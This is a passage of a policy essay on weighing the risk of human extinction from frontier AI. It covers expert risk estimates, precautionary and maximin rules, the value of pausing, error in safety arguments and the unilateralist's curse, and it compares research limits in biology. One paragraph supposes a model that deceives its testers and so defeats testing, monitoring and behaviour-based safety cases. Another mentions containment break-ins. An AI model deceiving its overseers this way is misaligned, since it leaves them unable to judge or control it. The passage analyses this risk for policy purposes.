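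These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. The surveyed researchers estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment by 2100, Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, and Amodei's estimate could include disasters that most people survive. The table compares three of the estimates with the rules above and does not adjust for these differences.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk | At 0.38% | At 5% | At 10% |
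|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's more lenient ceiling | 0.000001% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Aaronson's ceiling | 2% | Proceed | Stop | Stop |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Proceed | Stop, barely | Stop |
| Jones, the same with longer lives | 29% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 97% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

The choice of rule matters more than which of these estimates is used. Under three of the five rules, a person would give the same answer whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%. Two people who argue about whether the risk is 5% or 10% may actually disagree about whether AI will double human lifespans, or about whether anyone has the right to risk extinction.

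The table also compares proceeding with stopping for good, and Hubinger's figure gives a different result under the delay rule. In Bostrom's basic model, a starting risk of 10% justifies no wait if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, but a wait of about 19 months if safety work halves the risk each year. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. If that is right, a pause in which researchers carried on as before might achieve little, so a government that wanted a pause would need to use the time to increase safety work.

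An estimate of the risk from the whole industry doesn't show how much one decision would change that risk. If a country banned frontier training but others continued, the total risk might fall only from 10% to 8%. The ban should then be judged by whether that two-point reduction outweighs its drawbacks. But every company could use the same reasoning to justify continuing, by claiming that its own contribution is small. An agreement that binds everyone should therefore be judged using the estimate for the whole industry.

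Many people think these numbers are too unreliable to use. Nobody can check them against a record of past cases, and Axios notes that inside AI companies "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, in which case the estimates concern something that won't happen. He may be right, but he wrote this a month before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

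The objection is right that the odds can't be estimated precisely, and a law that treated a 9% risk differently from an 11% risk would be silly. But a legislature that weighs the risk against the benefits and lets the research continue is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point, whether or not anybody has estimated it. The benefits are just as speculative, so someone who dismisses Hubinger's 10% as guesswork can't rely on forecasts of 10% growth or 1,400-year lives.

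Rough estimates are enough when every credible one falls on the same side of the limit. Someone whose limit is 30% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 20%. Someone who shares Russell's ceiling can reject the gamble even on LeCun's figure, unless the true risk is thousands of times lower than the bound LeCun gave. Rough estimates can't settle the question when the limit falls in the middle of their range. Jones's limit of 4.9% is almost the same as the median researcher's estimate, so a small change in either would reverse the answer.

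## Deciding when the odds are disputed

Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction run from below 0.01% to above 10%, and no record of similar cases shows which estimate is best. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they do not. A legislature deciding whether to allow a much more capable AI model faces something closer to uncertainty, because it has estimates but good reason to doubt all of them.

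People still have to decide whether to restrict AI research when estimates of the risk are unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the dispute over AI with the one before the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers warned of disaster and NASA went ahead. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Doing nothing is also an option, and it has its own risks. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, would use cost-benefit analysis where the evidence is clear, and a precautionary rule where the evidence is unclear but serious harm is a real possibility.

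### The precautionary principle

People use "the precautionary principle" for rules of very different strength. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of environmentalists in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a threatening activity.

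In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) describes four versions of the precautionary principle that his colleague Richard Stewart identified. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Version | Rule | What it could mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out regulation | Congress may act before anyone proves that loss of control will happen |
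| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which harm appears | Stop training well short of the abilities that tests or forecasts link to danger |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Require the strongest available isolation and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Ban frontier training until a developer shows that it is safe |

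Sunstein thinks the weak form of the precautionary principle is a truism, but useful against companies that demand proof of harm before they accept any rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and finds that unsettled science could, at least in theory, require precautionary regulation. This is a good answer to anyone who treats scientific disagreement as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show whether the regulation should be an incident-reporting rule or a ban.

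### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". If it forbids any step that might do serious harm, it forbids both a risky activity and the ban on it. A ban on nuclear power avoids the risk of a meltdown, but the country may then burn more coal, which harms health and warms the climate. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein doubts that this was justified on health grounds, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation can cause.

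He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is kind and new technology is the threat. The *Counterpoint* in Communications of the ACM makes a similar complaint, citing Thomas Aquinas's remark that a captain who cared most about preserving his ship would never leave port. A ban on AI research could delay cures for diseases or leave the work to a less careful country.

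In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Noah Sachs replies that Sunstein has attacked a caricature. He treats the strong principle as a presumption in favor of regulating serious threats, which whoever creates the risk can overcome with evidence. American drug approval already works this way, and it hasn't paralyzed medicine. The evidence could even be a cost-benefit analysis, as long as the company has to produce it instead of the government.

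Hopster adds two limits. The first, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, is proportionality, meaning that a precaution must not be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. The second is a minimum standard of plausibility. A worse outcome can justify action on weaker evidence, but only if the threat meets that standard. Fears that 5G phone networks damage health do not meet it, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives a similar answer to the worry that anyone could get anything banned by inventing a big enough disaster. It argues that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

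These replies make the principle defensible, but they also make it much more like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The main remaining difference is who has to produce the evidence. Sunstein's objection still holds in some cases. If one country stopped and a more reckless one took over, precaution could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A short delay that bound every developer would carry much less of that risk.

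### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin, a more exact rule for uncertainty, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose building a new AI system is worth 10 if the system is safe and −100 if it is not, while never building it is worth 0. Under maximin, the choice is not to build, because −100 is worse than 0.

The maximin rule is appealing because it needs no probabilities, but that is also its main defect, since it would reject the system even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that it leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a fortune, because a car might hit them.

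The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) avoids such results by restricting when the rule applies. He takes three conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The people deciding must lack information about the probabilities or have good reason to doubt it, care little about the potential gains, and face some options with outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner argues that climate change meets all three conditions, partly because stabilizing emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. According to Hopster, he also wants to exclude unrealistic outcomes.

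Advanced AI plainly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and it probably meets the one about probabilities. The condition that people care little about the gains is much harder to meet, because those gains could include cures for most diseases. Gardiner's rule is therefore a poor argument for never building advanced AI. It is a better argument for waiting a few years, which would give up only a small part of the gains, at least for people who will live to see them. But the delay must remove the worst case. If extinction is possible whether or not one country pauses, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

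*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that these conditions capture what precaution is. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

Caution can also make sense when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism: people can't assign sharp probabilities, and they care more about bad outcomes than good ones even when they can. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

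In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak turns this second kind of caution into a rule that gives good outcomes less weight without ignoring them. Suppose the chance that the AI system is unsafe is 5%. Building it then yields at least −100, with a 95% chance of 110 more, so its expected value is 4.5. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome, which reduces 95% to about 90%. Building is then worth about −0.7, so the person refuses.

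Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. But she argues that when people choose for others whose attitudes they don't know, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This rule fits AI developers well because they cannot ask for everyone's consent. It is more useful here than maximin because a large enough benefit, or a small enough risk, can still justify going ahead.

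### The value of waiting

Besides building or not building, researchers can wait. Waiting is often the best choice, but only if they learn something from it. Suppose a delay reduces the value of a safe system from 10 to 9. If researchers use the time to find out whether the system is safe, they can cancel an unsafe one and lose nothing.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If unsafe (5%) | Expected value |
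|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait until the danger is known | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 9 | −100 | 3.55 |

Waiting until the danger is known is worth almost twice as much as building now, but waiting without learning anything is worse than building now, because the developer takes the same risk later for a smaller reward. Two people who agree on every number in the first row can therefore still disagree about a pause if they differ on how much it would teach them about the danger.

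Waiting for the research can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. Waiting loses 0.95 on average, and discovering every unsafe system would gain 5, so waiting is better than building now if it has more than a 19% chance of exposing an unsafe system. False alarms matter too, but if the research caught every unsafe system, waiting would still be better unless the research also flagged nearly half of the safe ones as unsafe.

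The two sides disagree about whether anyone can learn enough about a system's safety without building it. Supporters of a pause can point out that many lessons come from models that already exist. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks, for instance, didn't require a model more capable than all earlier ones. Opponents can reply that nobody knows which abilities a larger model will have until somebody trains it, so researchers who wait may study the wrong system for years. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

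Opponents can also say that a developer doesn't have to choose between waiting and gambling, because it can build the system in isolation and test it there. In the example, waiting is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 19% chance of exposing a danger that the isolated tests would miss. If those tests would safely catch four out of five unsafe systems, waiting would have to expose almost all the rest. The choice therefore depends heavily on how reliable containment is, and the July 2026 break-ins are evidence against assuming that it is highly reliable. They are weaker evidence about containment that developers have since improved.

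Businesses face a milder version of this choice when they decide when to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models that decision and finds that faster progress can be a reason to wait, because a better system will soon be available. But the value of waiting can be outweighed if the firm learns enough by using AI in production. The result applies only partly to dangerous research, since a firm that makes a mistake can usually try again.

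Waiting may also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of moving to a more capable system, which a pause stops, from the hazard of having the current one around, which continues. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if the knowledge gained reduces future danger by more than the danger people face during that month. In one worked case, a 12-month pause counts as only about seven and a half months because the later months add less knowledge, but it still reduces the chance of disaster from about 75% to 40%. A pause in which more computing power goes to safety research can do better if that computing power produces safety knowledge.

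### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A developer might answer all this with a report showing that the danger is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate should reassure people less than it seems to. The report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

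P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which brings the total risk to about a hundred times the reported figure. Making the report's own estimate smaller would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

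A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

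The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, is the best example for research policy. Its safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it looked. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the experiment was probably safe, but an important part of the argument for its safety had been wrong for those five years.

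*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider and spoke of even smaller odds, below one in 10⁴⁰, that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The chance that somebody had made a mistake was far larger, so a court could learn little from the figure alone.

Critics could say that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so not dropping it is just as risky and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their argument may be wrong. If the argument would raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but had only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

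Allowing for error changes low estimates far more than middling ones. LeCun puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01% at most. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that he is badly wrong, and that the risk is 5% if he is, should put it at about 0.26%, 26 times as high. The same correction reduces very high estimates. If there is a one-in-five chance that Tegmark's 90% rests on a mistake, and the risk is 5% in that case, the estimate falls to 73%. Doubt about the experts is therefore a reason to move toward the middle, which doesn't always favor restriction.

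The formula also shows how hard it would be to meet Stuart Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million. A single safety argument with a 1% chance of being flawed, and a 1% risk if it is, could not bring the total risk below one in 10,000. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would all fail only once in a million, and multiplying by the 1% risk gives one in 100 million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had something like this structure. Physicists argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the long lives of dense stars ruled out any that could swallow the Earth quickly.

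Safety arguments about AI are seldom independent of one another. A developer might rely on tests of what a model can do, monitoring of what it does, and its apparent good behavior, but a model that could deceive its testers might defeat all three. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work. This is a sensible requirement for frontier developers, provided the second team doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

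### When any one laboratory can go ahead

Even if each laboratory judges the danger carefully, the field as a whole may take too much risk. Suppose a project is harmful and each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compared it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The problem can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought European rabbits to Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, so a misjudgment by any one of them was enough to introduce the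 rabbits.

The 41% figure assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Frontier developers use similar methods and read the same papers, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their judgments always matched, the figure would be only 10%. But the developers gain from being first, which makes each of them more likely than a disinterested scientist to judge a project safe.

If a majority of the five laboratories had to approve the project, the chance of a wrong approval would fall from 41% to less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority votes, sharing evidence and deferring to existing laws as ways to follow what they call the principle of conformity. They also suggest that someone acting alone should consider what it means that everyone else has declined. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for their own fallibility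 largely escape the problem.

However, a vote among frontier developers leaves out many of those most likely to object, because a company that thought frontier AI too dangerous would never have built the means to develop it. It also leaves out nearly everyone the project could harm. These are good reasons for a public authority to decide instead of an industry committee.

Supporters of restriction tend to say less about the opposite of the curse, in which any one party can block a good project. If each of five countries can veto a project that would be good for everyone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the project has a 41% chance of being blocked. A treaty that allowed advanced AI only by unanimous consent would have this defect, and so would a treaty to pause advanced AI that every signatory had to ratify.

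*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and history gives it some support. Even Bostrom and colleagues admit that a lot of progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Society can usually recover from a maverick's mistakes, though, and it keeps the benefits of their successes. That is a strong argument for letting scientists pursue unpopular ideas, but it only weakly supports letting a single company risk human extinction, because no one could recover from that.

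### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a training run is dangerous, most runs will go ahead, but if the developer must prove that it is safe, many will not. Joshua MacLeod (2004), in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes shifting this burden from restricting an activity. A developer who meets the burden faces no restriction. He also notes that scientists by convention give priority to avoiding false alarms, whereas a precautionary approach gives priority to avoiding missed dangers.

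A developer is usually best able to produce the evidence, since it has the model, the records and the staff. If the government has to prove danger, the developer has little reason to look for it. When Sachs wrote, US law made the Environmental Protection Agency prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. He reported that basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware and toys.

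But putting the whole burden of proof on researchers would be wrong for most AI work. Nobody can prove that a theorem or a small weather model will never contribute to a disaster, and the right to do research means that scientists shouldn't have to. It would be fairer if the government first had to show, with evidence, that a particular kind of work could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The developer would then have to show that its own project kept the risk acceptably low, and an independent team would check the developer's argument.

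How much evidence the government needs at the first step should depend on what it wants to do. In the example, delaying a safe system is a loss of 1, banning it forever is a loss of 10, and allowing an unsafe one is a loss of 100, so a delay should require less evidence than a ban. Sunstein suggests something similar for weak precaution, with slight evidence supporting more research, better evidence supporting disclosure, and stronger evidence supporting controls.

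The second step also needs a standard that a developer could meet. A regulator would effectively ban the work by demanding proof of zero risk, or by demanding test results from a model that it forbids anyone to train. It could avoid this by approving the work in stages, so that tests on each model supply the evidence for or against training a slightly more capable one.

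## What makes a boundary clear, tested on other sciences

Developers can't meet a burden of proof unless they know which projects carry one, so the law has to define the dangerous work in advance. Supporters of restriction often ask for a clear line, but a line can be clear in one way and vague in another. Five tests distinguish these kinds of clarity.

1. Researchers can see the line before they cross it.
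2. Two inspectors who examine the same project separately reach the same answer.
3. The line tracks the danger, so that most work beyond it is dangerous and most work short of it is not.
4. Researchers can't easily evade the line by redesigning a project so that it is permitted but just as dangerous.
5. Officials can revise the line as they learn more.

These tests conflict with one another. Inspectors agree most easily about things they can count, but those are seldom exactly the things that cause harm. If a limit is easy to revise, officials can correct mistakes in it, but companies can also lobby to loosen it as soon as it starts to cost them money.

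### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and a duty to drive with reasonable care a standard. When a legislature writes a rule, it decides beforehand what people may do. A standard leaves much of that decision to a judge or an official, who looks at the circumstances of the case.

A speed limit is easy to check and agree on, because the driver has a speedometer and any two police officers with working radar will get the same number. But speed is an imperfect measure of danger. If the limit is 65 miles an hour, a careful driver doing 75 on an empty highway breaks the limit, while an exhausted driver doing 60 in fog doesn't. Legislators chose speed because faster driving is more dangerous on average, but no single number can also account for weather, traffic and tiredness. Lowering the limit would prohibit more harmless driving, and raising it would allow more dangerous driving.

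A duty of reasonable care can take all of this into account, and nobody can evade it by driving at 64. But drivers have to guess what a court will consider reasonable. Cautious drivers will stay well short of what a court would allow, while reckless ones will risk exceeding it. Courts also usually apply this standard after a crash. For research that might cause a catastrophe, someone would have to apply it before the work began, and scientists would then depend on that person's judgment.

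Real laws usually mix the two, and so do the lines that biologists and governments have drawn around dangerous or disputed research over the past 50 years.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumor genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that those genes could get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes in *E. coli*, but he held off because he couldn't be certain he and his staff were safe.

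Other groups soon put foreign genes into *E. coli* deliberately. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The first would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as the pieces that bacteria pass to one another. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be lost.

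Biologists could tell in advance whether an experiment crossed this line, because the line depended on the materials they used rather than their results. For a larger group of experiments, which joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the signatories set only a weak standard, asking scientists not to undertake them "lightly". Many scientists protested against the pause, but everyone observed it.

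The pause ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, where about 150 scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched each kind of experiment to a level by its estimated risk. At the lowest level, people wore lab coats and did not eat or smoke at work, while at the highest they entered through air locks and showered on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and any culture of more than 10 liters whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. The 10-liter limit is easy to measure, but it does not mark a natural point at which a culture becomes dangerous.

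Besides using physical barriers, scientists had to work with bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The statement allowed weaker physical containment for experiments that used safer organisms. This addressed the problem of evasion well, because a biologist who redesigned an experiment to qualify for a cheaper laboratory also made it safer.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. These levels came close to measuring what mattered, which was whether the bacteria could survive if they escaped.

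Legislators proposed legal controls on the research in the 1970s, but none became law. NIH didn't need one, because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could stop paying. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. People on both sides of the AI debate can use this history, because it shows that leading scientists can badly overestimate a new danger and that a short pause with a way to end it can do very little harm when they do.

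The scientists at Asilomar had an interest in the outcome, since strict laws would have slowed their work. *Taking responsibility*, a study published for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. That is a fair criticism of letting scientists draw the line themselves, but it doesn't show that they drew it in the wrong place.

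The guidelines' scope has held up less well than their levels. A line based on a technique was easy to see in 1976, but it left out hazards that didn't need the technique. The guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so they don't cover a laboratory that works with a dangerous natural virus without using either. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all research involving biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease.

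### The 14-day limit on embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and most countries that permit embryo research have adopted it. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), scientists must stop 14 days after they began creating the embryo, or when the primitive streak appears, if that happens first. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form.

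Warnock wanted a limit that nobody could dispute. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". She also said that the committee had not chosen the number arbitrarily. The limit is a compromise between people who think an embryo deserves protection from the start and people who think it deserves little until much later. It isn't based on danger, since a 15-day embryo threatens nobody. A society can settle how to treat embryos by compromise, but no compromise changes how contagious a virus is or what an AI model can do.

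The 14-day limit also lasted because, until recently, scientists could not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long, so for decades the limit did not restrict their work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that scientists now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it. Calls to loosen the limit have grown as a result. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day limit without setting a new number of days, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021).

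Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), wants to let researchers apply, project by project, to study embryos beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The outer limit would still be a countable number of days, but a standard would govern the two weeks before it. Only Parliament can make the change, and the 14-day limit still applied in mid-2026. The HFEA reports that some opponents want scientists to do more research on the first 14 days before Parliament extends the limit.

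Parliament has updated the 1990 act only once, and PoliticsHome presents this as a growing obstacle to innovation. The slow pace also has an advantage, because people who accepted the compromise could trust that it would not change as soon as it became inconvenient. But the act's drafters did not foresee embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells and which resemble embryos to varying degrees. An inspector has to decide whether such a structure is an embryo before applying a limit counted in days.

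### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 scientists announced they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. They hoped to learn how a pandemic might begin, but critics feared the work might start one. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers in the field voluntarily paused this work until January 2013, and the US government issued new rules the next month.

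In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund (Klotz and Koblentz). The Covid pandemic made it obvious that rules limited to particular viruses, or to the deadliest kinds, can miss dangerous ones. Covid kills a small proportion of the people it infects, but it devastated the world because it spread so easily. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a federal advisory board wanted reviews to include pathogens with lower fatality rates.

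Whether the rules applied also depended on federal funding. Boston University said its own disputed study fell outside them because the government had not paid for it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

A broader policy followed in 2024. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had criticized the government's rules for years, gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific", Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. Universities prepared to follow it from May 6, 2025. That month, President Trump ordered a replacement, and NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines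 had passed without a new policy. The White House issued one on July 20, 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the earlier list-based approach with what it calls a risk-based one. It bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might lead to such an outcome, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

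ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". It is a standard in the lawyers' sense, but not a very clear one. It defines significant negative consequences as an event with "a substantially negative outcome", which is nearly circular, although it gives examples, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. A project has the potential to go wrong if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two experts could easily disagree about what is trivial.

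Lipsitch wants tighter control of this research, but he thinks officials could apply the new policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. If a rule defines the line by results, it is therefore hard for scientists to know beforehand whether an experiment will cross it.

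The suspensions after Trump's 2025 order suggest that this kind of line stops a lot of harmless work. NIH paused 40 projects, and about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agencies had written their guidance and set up the review body.

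The advantage of the broad definition is that a scientist can no longer avoid review by choosing a virus that isn't on a list. Switching to private money still avoids review in some cases, although an institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report its privately funded work of this kind. A complete ban would need an act of Congress.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. *Biological risk from the mirror world* gives the example of glucose, whose mirror image is a different molecule called L-glucose. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognize their targets largely by shape, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium.

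Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that one could threaten humanity's existence (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Some of them had an interest in continuing the work, which makes the warning more credible. They asked colleagues not to pursue research that could result in mirror bacteria, but also stressed how much science owes to free research (*Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*).

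Making a self-replicating mirror organism is an excellent place to draw the line, because a cell either is one or isn't, and hardly anyone would need to make one to earn a living or cure a disease. But if the warning is right, making even one could be irreversible, so inspectors would need to stop the work earlier, and how much earlier is disputed. Scientists have already made mirror versions of some of a cell's parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, according to the UN scientific advisory board's March 2026 findings in BBC Science Focus. Mirror molecules could also be useful as medicines, partly because the body is slow to break them down.

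The mirror ribosome is one candidate for an earlier line. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, so a working mirror version could produce most of the parts that a mirror cell needs. Some scientists regard it as the step nobody should take, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*, a weak source that cites the World Health Organization. According to the same article, a British government note would draw the line between mirror components and a self-replicating cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror organism is far beyond current science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature (*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

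For now the line depends mostly on funders and voluntary restraint. Two funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make a mirror organism, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) has suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. The US pathogen policy includes mirror organisms in its funding ban, but only in a footnote. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned the research by law. It is too early to say whether the call has worked, because nobody was close to making a mirror cell.

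### The four lines compared

| Test | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Embryos, 14 days | US pathogen policy, 2026 | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in advance | Yes, since scientists choose the materials | Yes | Often not, since it depends on results | Yes for a whole cell, disputed for its parts |
| Inspectors agree | Mostly | Yes, except on embryo models | Often not | Yes for a whole cell |
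| Tracks the danger | Roughly, but it proved too strict | No, it is a moral compromise | Poorly at the edges | Yes, if the warning is right |
| Hard to evade | Yes, while NIH paid for most of the work | Mostly | Harder than a list, but private money is a partial way out | Hard, but work on parts could bring people close |
| Revisable | Yes, with experience | Only by Parliament | Yes, so easily that researchers can't plan | Yes, since it is mostly voluntary |

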